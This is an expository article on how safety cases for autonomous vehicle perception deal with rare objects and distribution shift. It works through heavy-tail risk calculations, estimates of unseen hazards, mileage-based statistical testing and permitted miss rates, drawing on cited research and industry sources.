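# Rare objects and distribution shift in the safety case for autonomous vehicle perception

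## What perception systems do and what a safety case must show

An autonomous vehicle's perception system consists of sensors and software that turn signals from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves) into a list of objects and road features with their positions. Engineers train the software on recorded examples and test it on other recordings. The most dangerous things on a road are mostly rare in both sets, and the vehicle may later encounter places and weather that differ from those in the recordings. Whoever deploys the vehicle must therefore use the test results to argue that it is safe in conditions that the tests covered little or not at all.

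Driver assistance and automated driving systems use the same kind of perception software. Driver assistance steers, brakes or does both while a human supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of supervised systems that can drive an entire trip across a city. However much they drive, these systems are still driver assistance because a person must watch the road and catch their errors, a job nobody in the car has in driverless operation.

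### A pedestrian at night

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second, might approach a pedestrian crossing an unlit road. In the classic design, the car's sensor signals pass through a chain of separate programs.

Perception starts with the sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says that lidar gives three-dimensional shape, cameras give colour and text, and radar gives speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Lidar supplies its own light, so at night it can detect objects outside the headlight beams, where a camera records little.

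Detection software then picks out the pixels or laser points that belong to one object and assigns a confidence score. If the pedestrian's score stays below the developers' threshold, the system misses the pedestrian. A late detection also counts as a miss, because at this speed every half-second of delay uses up more than five metres of braking room. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The software then lists a cloud of steam or a reflection on wet asphalt as an object, and the car may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind it.

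Classification gives the object a label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or sign. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones, so it associated yellow with road signs. Tracking software links the detections from one frame (a single image or laser sweep) to the next and calculates the object's speed. Prediction software extends the object's path a few seconds ahead, partly on the basis of its label, so it may fail to predict that a pedestrian labelled as a sign will step off the pavement. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control software applies the brakes.

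Clothing can make this chain fail in cars already on sale. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-research body, reports on three 2023 models with automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, that researchers drove toward an adult-sized dummy at 25 miles per hour. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern much like a road worker's outfit, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all, whatever the street lighting. More light did not always help with other clothes either. When the dummy wore white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% under weak street lighting but by only 62% under lighting twice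 as strong.

Human drivers recognise the moving strips as a walking person. IIHS is unsure why two of the three systems failed on them, and a braking test can't show the cause, because the car fails to brake whether the system misses the pedestrian, mislabels them or loses track of them. Three models are also a small sample of a technology that changes fast. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the motoring organisation AAA found that such systems avoided a pedestrian in 60% of its night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. The effects of high-visibility clothing in AAA's tests still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

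Many newer systems blur these steps. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network at once, using errors in the driving to adjust even the earliest image processing. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. One good reason for it, given in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that developers of a separate perception program may tune it to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. But a system that doesn't produce an explicit list of objects is harder to test, because testers can't count the objects it missed and can only see whether the car braked.

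The survey also calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, since many systems under that name keep considerable internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system. Waymo's engineers train the parts jointly, but the model still produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer of software checks each planned path before the car follows it. That layer can stop a path that leads into a pedestrian only if some part of the system has detected the pedestrian. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. That judgement also favours Waymo, which has the longest head start.

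Researchers disagree about whether end-to-end training helps or hurts with rare cases. Nebot and Berrio Perez think it helps because the network learns from the driving of huge fleets, and they cite early operational evidence. They concede that a network trained only to imitate human drivers stays weak where examples are sparse, so developers add a second round of training on collected and simulated rare cases. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, speculates that bad behavior is hard to train out of an end-to-end network once the network has learned it.

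### Training data, test data and the road

Training data are the recordings the software learns from. Test data are recordings that the developers hold back to measure the result. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate for any safety-critical use, because this shows whether the software has learned something general or memorised its examples. Separating them does not protect against a gap that both sets share. If the same cars collected both sets in the same dry cities, a high score shows only how well the software performs in those conditions.

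The operational design domain is a written description, and the training data may not cover everything it includes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, and the developers never claimed the detector would recognise it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the detector may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The detector may also fail to learn another European sign that is in the data because of how the developers set up the training.

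Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in the training or test data and the mix that occurs in use. Hodge and colleagues define several kinds using probability notation. Here, x is the input, an image, and y is its correct label.

Covariate shift is a change in appearance. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Rain is the standard example. Drops on the lens and reflections on the road produce images unlike those from sunny days, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". A worn camera mounting that makes the picture shake has the same kind of effect, even though the world outside hasn't changed.

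In concept shift, or changed meaning, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Koopman gives a driving example close to this. If a stop sign is on a fixed pole and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a road worker and the pole is loose, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". When the software's only input is the red octagon, that input is identical in both cases, but the correct response differs. When the input covers the whole scene, it includes clues such as the foot of the pole or the worker's vest, and the problem is closer to one of unfamiliar appearance. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which inputs the designers chose.

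Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the appearance of objects with a given label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a system trained in a city with mostly cars might be deployed in one with many cyclists. The cyclists look the same as those in the training data, but there are more of them, so any weakness the software has with cyclists causes errors more often.

The changed mix is a change in base rates, or how often each thing occurs. A detection rate (the share of real objects that the software detects) means little for safety without the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car encounters ten flooded lanes in a million miles, and that its software detects 99% of them and gives 100 false alarms over the same distance. About one alarm in eleven is then real, and the car misses one flood every ten million miles. In a city with ten times as much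 flooding, the same software with the same detection rate misses one flood every million miles, and about half of its alarms are real.

### Rare, missing and newly combined

People in the industry call a situation that a vehicle handles badly an "edge case", often implying that it was too unusual to worry about. Koopman proposes a more useful definition, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data or absent from it, whether or not people find it unusual.

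Some edge cases are rare in the real world. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that hold road traffic for crossing jet fighters. Collecting more data is a slow way to find such cases. Koopman compares it to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include the grand prize because its odds are about 1 in 292 million.

Other things are common in the world but missing from the data. For example, a test fleet that avoids construction zones may record no high-visibility vests. More data does help here, once somebody notices the gap. Gaps can be hard to notice when they lie between familiar conditions. A team with plenty of data from dry roads and rainy ones may never consider roads that are still damp after rain, which the software might treat as either dry or rainy.

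The hand-held stop sign belongs to neither group. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the software has not learned this combination of them. Counting the kinds of object in a data set will not reveal the problem, and the possible combinations far outnumber the objects. Each combination may be very unlikely, but together the unlikely ones can account for much of the total risk, which engineers call a heavy tail.

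Koopman also says that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, something on which it had too little training. This seems too broad, because a definition that treats every error as missing data can't help anyone find the cause. In the example from Hodge and colleagues, the sign was in the data but still went unlearned. That points to a fault in the training procedure, which more pictures of the sign may not fix.

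### From a perception error to a crash

Most perception errors harm nobody. Software that misses a pedestrian in one frame usually detects them in the next, and it could miss someone walking away along the pavement for much longer without consequence. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception components, sets out what else has to go wrong for an error to cause harm. In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A run of misperceived frames can make the car turn when another vehicle is too close, but this causes a crash only if that vehicle cannot stop in time.

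A raw count of perception errors is therefore a poor measure of danger. So is a count of crashes alone, because a car can make a serious error and still avoid a crash if another driver brakes quickly. Koopman argues that developers can't rely on such luck as they deploy more cars.

With driver assistance, a supervising human can catch the system's errors before they cause a crash. A supervised fleet's safety record is therefore hard to apply to driverless use, because some of the good results are due to the supervisors. Driverless fleets instead have remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the vehicle when it asks for help. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) stresses that Waymo's remote staff give information and direction and do not drive. Koopman still regards such staff as essential to safety, but notes that the vehicle has to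 recognise that it needs help, and machine-learning software tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar input. Even after a request, the human may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. Remote assistance would do almost nothing for the pedestrian at night, because a person the software has missed triggers no request, and there would be no time to answer one.

### Claim, argument and evidence

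A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Favarò and colleagues take this definition from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. "Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, so a safety case does not have to show that the risk is zero. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

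A safety case begins with a top-level claim, for instance that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night within its operational design domain. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones, such as a minimum detection rate at a certain distance on unlit roads. Track tests, held-back recordings, simulation and driving logs provide evidence for the smallest claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. For perception, the hardest step is explaining why test results should hold on roads that differ from the test conditions.

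Developers could once assemble their test reports without stating the safety argument those reports supported. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that this no longer suffices for automated vehicles. Nobody can fully specify an open road in advance, so the requirements are incomplete, and so are the tests drawn from them. The paper therefore calls for a safety case that both argues that the risk is low and includes reasons to trust that argument and its evidence. Regulators have moved in the same direction. A draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the new rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*,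 2026).

A safety case must show, for each hazard, how often the vehicle will encounter it, how often the perception system will miss it under those conditions, and how often a miss will cause harm. Engineers can estimate all three for pedestrians in dark clothing, using traffic records and tests. But for an object that nobody on the team has thought of, they have no figure for how often the vehicle will encounter it and no test data on how often the system will miss it.

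## Calculations of how rare events add up

One can calculate the total risk even from hazards that nobody has thought of, and how fast that risk shrinks as test cars drive further and engineers fix what they find. The result depends heavily on how many kinds of rare hazard there are.

### Two worlds with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds, using invented numbers for illustration. In both worlds, a car runs into an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both lists add up to one surprise per million miles, so the two cars start out equally dangerous.

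In the short-list world, the test cars encounter each kind about ten times. The chance of missing a particular kind is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developers have almost certainly seen all 100. If they fix every fault they see, the car is nearly safe. In the long-list world, each kind appears on average once per 100 billion miles, so in a billion miles the developers see only about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds. Fixing all of those removes 1% of the risk and raises the average distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles.

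In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post, Koopman assumes one critical mishap per 100 million miles and testing for up to ten times that distance. The resulting billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from ever reaching acceptable safety.

"Ceiling" is a slight overstatement, because the long-list developers would have removed 63% of the risk after 100 billion miles, though no test programme will drive that far. On the slide about the real world, Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". He is right to do so, because the comparison shows what effect a heavy tail would have but doesn't establish that roads have one.

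The comparison also optimistically assumes that one sighting is enough for a fix and that every fix works. Suppose instead that engineers need ten examples of each kind before they can train the software to handle it. After a billion miles, the short-list world would still have about 46% of its original risk. A second billion miles would reduce that to half a percent.

### The risk left after T miles

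The same reasoning works for any mix of rare and common surprises. Let r_i be the rate per mile at which kind i occurs. If occurrences are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance of driving T miles without encountering kind i is exp(−r_i T). A kind that has turned up is fixed and contributes nothing further, while one that has not still contributes its full rate r_i. The expected risk left after T miles is therefore

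R(T) = Σ r_i exp(−r_i T)

with the sum running over all kinds. Common kinds drop out quickly because the exponential becomes tiny. Extremely rare kinds barely shrink at all. A single kind contributes most when r_i is 1/T, so after a billion miles the worst individual kinds left are those that occur about once per billion miles. Surprises also differ in severity, and a safety engineer would multiply each term by the harm that kind causes. A rare kind that kills people can then outweigh many common ones that dent bumpers.

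How fast R(T) falls depends on how the rates are spread. Suppose that engineers rank the kinds from most to least common, and that the k-th has the rate C k^(−a), where C is a constant and a is greater than 1. Word frequencies in text roughly follow such a power law. After T miles, the developers have probably seen the kinds with r_k T above 1, which means those up to rank K = (CT)^(1/a). The risk beyond that rank is about

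C K^(1−a) / (a − 1)

and substituting for K gives something proportional to T^(−(1 − 1/a)). The kinds close to rank K, some seen and some not, change the constant in front but not the exponent.

For a = 2, the exponent is one half, so cutting the remaining risk tenfold takes 100 times as many miles. As a approaches 1, the tail becomes heavier and the exponent approaches zero. At a = 1.25, a tenfold cut takes 100,000 times as many miles.

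In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derives the same sum for a simple learning program that memorises labelled examples and fails on anything it has not seen. When all kinds are equally common, its error falls exponentially, which is why the short-list world becomes safe so abruptly. When frequencies follow a power law, the error falls as a power law with the exponent above.

Perception software generalises as well as memorises, so a network that has learned to detect a sofa lying in the road may also detect an armchair. But generalisation doesn't always change the rate of improvement. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies networks that learn to classify synthetic data in which small features combine into larger ones. After a long initial phase, their error also falls with Hutter's exponent. That exponent doesn't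 apply to every task, because when networks learned to predict the next item in a sequence, the frequencies of the features made no difference to the long-run rate. None of this work measures *a* for road hazards, which is the number a safety case would need.

### Estimating the rate of unseen kinds

Developers can estimate the remaining risk without knowing any of the rates. The estimation method goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to find most of the remaining variants.

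The Good-Turing estimate of R(T), the rate at which new kinds will appear after T miles, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by T. Kind i turns up exactly once in T miles with probability r_i T exp(−r_i T). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once, which equals T times R(T), so dividing the observed number by T estimates R(T).

In Koopman's long-list world, the developers should find about 990 kinds that occurred exactly once in their billion miles. Dividing this count by the miles driven gives an estimate of one new kind per 1.01 million miles, which matches the direct calculation. In the short-list world, the expected number of kinds seen once is 0.045, so the count will almost always be zero. A team can tell which world it is in by checking whether the kinds of surprise it has found occurred more than once.

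A count of zero does not prove that no new kinds remain. If the true rate of new kinds were above three per billion miles, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time, so the short-list developers can claim at 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one new kind per 330 million miles. That bound is still about 330 times lower than one new kind per million miles.

*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) proves that the estimate converges on the right value when the frequencies of rare kinds fall off roughly as a power law, and that hardly any other method could converge faster. For driving, the difficulty lies more in the counting, because someone has to decide when two events are of the same kind. If engineers file every object on the road under "debris", they will have few kinds seen only once and a reassuringly low estimate, but if they separate sofas from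 armchairs, nearly every object will count as a new kind and the estimate will be high.

Fixes also distort the count. Once the software handles a kind of situation, the car no longer fails there, so a log of failures shows that kind only once, however often it recurs. In the short-list world, the log would show 100 kinds seen once each, and the estimate based on it would be one new kind per 10 million miles, when the true rate is one per 22 billion miles. Developers therefore have to log the situations themselves, including those the car now handles well.

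The estimate covers only kinds that have never appeared, although a kind with one or two examples may be nearly as dangerous. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum, and uses the result to decide where a machine-learning system should not answer. The paper works with sensor data rather than driving, but its minimum addresses the problem of needing ten examples per fix. In the car industry, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a project report by the German reliability consultancy JHP, describes applying a statistical method from reliability engineering to the risk from scenarios not yet identified within an operational design domain.

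### Why learning slows in the tail

Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the rarer a hazard is, the harder it is for a neural network to learn. Developers train a network in small steps, each time using a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. If only one example in a million is safety-critical, most batches contain none, and the gradient reflects almost entirely the variation between ordinary scenes.

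Liu and Feng's theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages over all examples, and the other keeps only the contributions from safety-critical ones. Both give the correct gradient on average, but if a fraction ρ of the examples is critical, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten, but the variance grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

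The proof assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual contributions are about as large for ordinary scenes as for critical ones. Liu and Feng accept that these conditions hold only approximately, and that the second holds mainly at the start of training. They also write that common methods for rebalancing training data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to one. The shortage of rare examples worsens as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. In a longer draft of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would have to travel about 100 million miles to record a single fatal event.

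Liu and Feng also claim that the problem is rarity itself, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. This seems to conflict with Koopman's two worlds, where surprises are equally rare in total and only the number of kinds differs. The car that faces few kinds of surprise becomes nearly safe, while the car that faces many hardly improves. Liu and Feng may be right about the noise in a single training step, but the shape of the distribution greatly affects how much risk is left after testing and fixing.

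Liu and Feng suggest three remedies. Developers can train on more rare events, build models that reason better from little data (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), or reduce the number of dangerous situations, for example with defensive driving rules and roadside sensors.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), writing for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give a more pessimistic rate in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Their argument considers ambiguity as well as the heavy tail. In an everyday scene, slowing down and changing lanes may both be proper, but the recording shows only the one the driver chose. Even after a network has learned such a scene perfectly, examples of the different choices keep pushing it back and forth.

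If a rare kind of example makes up a share p of the training data, its useful signal grows as pT over T training steps. Noise from common scenes accumulates like a random walk and grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore p√(Td), and the network learns the rare kind only when this ratio reaches some constant. The data needed grow as 1/p², so a kind that is half as common requires four times as many examples in total, rather than twice as many. For a power-law tail, this halves the exponent from the coverage formula. The table shows the effect for a few illustrative values of a.

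| Tail exponent a | Factor of extra miles for a tenfold cut in risk, if one sighting is enough | Factor of extra data for a tenfold cut in error, with the training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1.25 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

In the last row, the error falls as T^(−0.1), which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare with the slow improvement of large language models. This comparison is weak evidence about cars because it comes from text, and a value of a that reproduces a known exponent is not a measurement of the tail on roads. The proof covers a small network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data in which 90% of the examples are labeled by coin flip. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse.

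The ambiguity argument also applies better to driving decisions than to perception. There may be several good ways to pass a parked van, but there is usually one right answer to whether a pedestrian is standing behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves list separate training for perception as a way to reduce the noise. A perception system may therefore improve at a rate closer to the coverage rate, which is already slow.

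### Searching for failures automatically

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a system can score well while failing every time a fallen motorcyclist lies in the road facing traffic. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose that developers instead look for the worst scenario, measured by the average error over many variations of that scenario. Averaging within a scenario keeps one mislabelled image from dominating the training.

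Mobileye's tool for this, Meteor, is an AI agent that works with images and text. It starts with the current model's failures on its training data and proposes a cause for each. In one example, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to classify a shape as a person. The agent then searches millions of hours of indexed recordings for phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does much worse than average on the clips the agent finds, the agent accepts the explanation and sends those clips to training. Where real footage is too scarce, it generates video.

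Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable". The posts promote Mobileye's product and give no error rates from before and after its use. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) also presents Meteor and a companion tool, Genario, as a way to find and resolve rare failures systematically. Mobileye has a commercial interest in arguing against reliance on ever more data, because its competitors rely on it. But researchers elsewhere support the general idea. Chang, Shen and colleagues at Nvidia, which also sells self-driving technology, argue that waiting for users to encounter errors becomes less productive as the remaining errors get rarer, and that developers should test for them in advance. Koopman's 2018 slides had already presented a tool called Hologram for testing and retraining networks on edge cases from a fleet's recordings.

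By 2026, Koopman doubted that developers could catch enough cases in the foreseeable future, because ordinary things combine in too many ways and the world keeps changing. Koopman expected AI-generated training data to help with some combinations but probably not to be enough. Retraining may also fail to fix a known problem, as happened with robotaxis and school buses. Koopman asked only that developers catch enough cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and thought this was easily a decade away, if it was possible at all.

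In the long-list world of the two-worlds calculation, a billion recorded miles contain 1% of the kinds of surprise. An agent that starts from recorded failures can't start from the other 99%, however well it searches, but it can still help a lot if many kinds share a cause. People wrapped in blankets, people behind low walls and people half-hidden by a car bonnet look like three surprises, but if the software misses all of them because it relies on seeing legs, one correction could fix all three, along with others that no car has recorded. Automated search would then make the list much shorter. Mobileye's example makes this plausible for pedestrians. Automated search does little for hazards with nothing in common, and nobody has published a count of how many road surprises share causes. Without that count, the claim that the surprises are enumerable is unconfirmed, and Koopman's doubt is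 the safer assumption for a safety case.

### How many miles without a failure

Another approach is to measure the total failure rate directly, without using the list of hazards. A heavy tail does not impair this measurement. Both of Koopman's worlds begin with one surprise per million miles, and a test fleet would measure that rate equally well in either.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be a car's rate of fatal failures per mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through one mile without any. The chance of getting through n miles is R^n. To reach confidence C that the car is at least this good, n must be large enough that a worse car would have had a failure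 with probability C or more. That means C = 1 − R^n, or

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10^−8, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator is −1.09 × 10^−8, which gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is a minimum, because a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles under the same statistical model. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one could be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate.

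*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, records a disagreement about these numbers. Derek Jones objects to the assumption of a 100-car fleet, which would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would take 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who works on software reliability, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before mass operation is allowed. Regulators likewise have to decide whether a new airliner will be safe before it enters service, although they can see later that most airliners were safe.

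Driving enough miles is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, now that Waymo's cars alone have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate. Each fix changes the car, so strictly speaking the count starts again. A team that keeps improving its software therefore never completes the test on any one version.

### Counting what was known before the test

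Kalra and Paddock use no information about the car from before its first mile. In practice, developers have already run simulations and track tests and checked the safety software. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the road results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it to a posterior as the miles accumulate.

When a fleet has had few failures or none, the result of a Bayesian calculation depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which no engineer can justify in detail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires engineers to state only how confident they are that the car meets a certain target. The method then searches all priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least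 confidence after the test.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before road testing, that their car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts this 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human fatality rate. Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds that the car meets the target. These odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the fleet must drive 476 million miles. A prior confidence of 50% gives 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, although "confidence" has a different meaning in each method.

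A strong prior saves about 200 million miles, but the saving is valid only if the engineers have good evidence for the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. These subsystems are a reasonable basis for confidence in the brakes but a much weaker one for confidence in perception, because they can't respond to a pedestrian the car has missed. If the prior confidence comes mostly from test recordings, it also has the same gaps as the recordings, which can be large, as the long-list world shows. One acknowledged limit of the method is that it can never support a claim that the car is better than the original target, however far the fleet drives.

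### Widening operation in steps

Companies often start with a few cars and add more as the safe miles accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much confidence those miles can justify. They calculate the chance that a fleet will get through a limited further distance without a mishap, leaving aside whether the car meets a lifetime target.

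The calculation starts with a prior probability that the car has no dangerous faults, or so few that they won't matter over the distance in question. For the remaining probability, Bishop and colleagues assume the worst case, which is a car bad enough to crash fairly soon but good enough to have got this far by luck. A terrible car would already have crashed. Even under this assumption, safe miles extend what they call the confidence horizon, the further distance the fleet can drive with the required chance of avoiding any mishap.

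If the required confidence is 95%, a prior of 92% gives a horizon of five times the distance already driven. A prior of 82% gives a horizon equal to that distance, and a prior of 50% gives a fifth of it. For a horizon of a hundred times the distance driven, developers would need a prior of about 95%, so the driving would have added almost nothing to their confidence.

In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the developers have 80% prior confidence and want a 90% chance of no mishap, which gives a horizon of three times the past distance. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the horizon is 39 vehicle-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars. A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, a horizon of five times the past distance lasts only about one and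 a half times the time already elapsed. If the factory quadruples its output after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. Developers can limit such drops by raising production in stages.

A single mishap reduces the confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious crash would be a strong warning. But any large fleet on public roads will eventually have one, even if the cars are acceptably safe. They therefore consider the method suitable for the whole life of vehicles in mines or factories, but only for the early period of cars on public roads.

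The calculation also assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. Chambers says that changing any line of code or network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. Bishop and colleagues would let developers count the old miles if they can show convincingly that an update makes the car no less safe, because any error would then be on the cautious side. This is hard to show for perception, since retraining can raise the average detection rate but make the software miss a rare object that it used to detect. Strigini agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because miles that wouldn't support a claim even if the car and roads never changed can't support it when they do.

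Expansion to new places most directly breaks the assumption that future driving conditions will resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and note that one test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million safe miles in a dry city, and the calculation extends to five times that distance. This record could justify another 250 million miles there, but not the first million in a city where lanes flood every month, because the cars have hardly ever encountered a flooded lane.

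## Calculations from an accepted crash risk to a permitted miss rate

A good safety record in a dry city is weak evidence of safety in a city that floods, because the record combines all hazards into one figure. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from each hazard separately. They can also start from an accepted crash rate and calculate the share of hazards that the perception system is allowed to miss.

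### One sum for many hazards

For each kind of hazard i, let e_i be the number of encounters per mile, m_i the miss rate (the share of encounters in which the system misses the hazard) and h_i the chance that a miss causes harm. The expected number of harmful misses per mile is

Σ e_i m_i h_i

with the sum running over all kinds. The table works this out for three kinds, using invented numbers as an illustration.

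| Hazard | Encounters per million miles | Miss rate | Chance that a miss causes harm | Harmful misses per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking ahead | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Person lying in the lane | 1 | 1 in 5 | 50% | 0.10 |

People lying in the lane account for 77% of the risk, although the car encounters 100,000 braking cars for every such person. Halving the miss rate for these people would remove ten times as much risk as halving it for braking cars.

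An average over all objects does not show this. In a million miles the system misses 0.4 of about 110,000 hazards, so its overall detection rate is 99.9996%. If it missed every person lying in the lane, the rate would still be 99.9989%, but the risk would be four times as high. With a heavy tail of hazards, the table would have thousands of rows like the last one, and engineers would have to guess most of the numbers in them.

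In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) splits the risk by operating condition, such as sunshine or heavy rain. The overall accident rate is then the average of the rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles driven in it. If a fleet has no accidents but spends more time than expected in conditions that its developers have hardly tested, the estimated accident rate can still rise. A calculation based only on total miles would not show this, and Popov criticises conservative Bayesian inference on these grounds. In a small example with 500 miles of driving, that method was slightly more optimistic than the weighted calculation when there were no accidents, and too pessimistic to be useful after two accidents.

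### From deaths per hour to misses per decision

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021), a set of slides for a November 2021 symposium of the AI research association AAAI, works backwards from the death rate for human driving. In the US, that rate is about 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. Lala assumes that a car's perception system makes safety-critical decisions, such as whether a shape ahead is a plastic bag or a person, 10 times an hour on a highway in daylight and 100 times an hour in city traffic, at night or in bad weather.

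Dividing the death rate by the number of decisions gives a permitted miss rate of 1 in 18 million in the easy conditions and 1 in 180 million in the hard ones. Lala rounds this to one error in 10 to 100 million decisions. The slides give 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as an excellent miss rate for machine learning, so even software that achieved 1 in 10,000 would miss at least 1,800 times too often.

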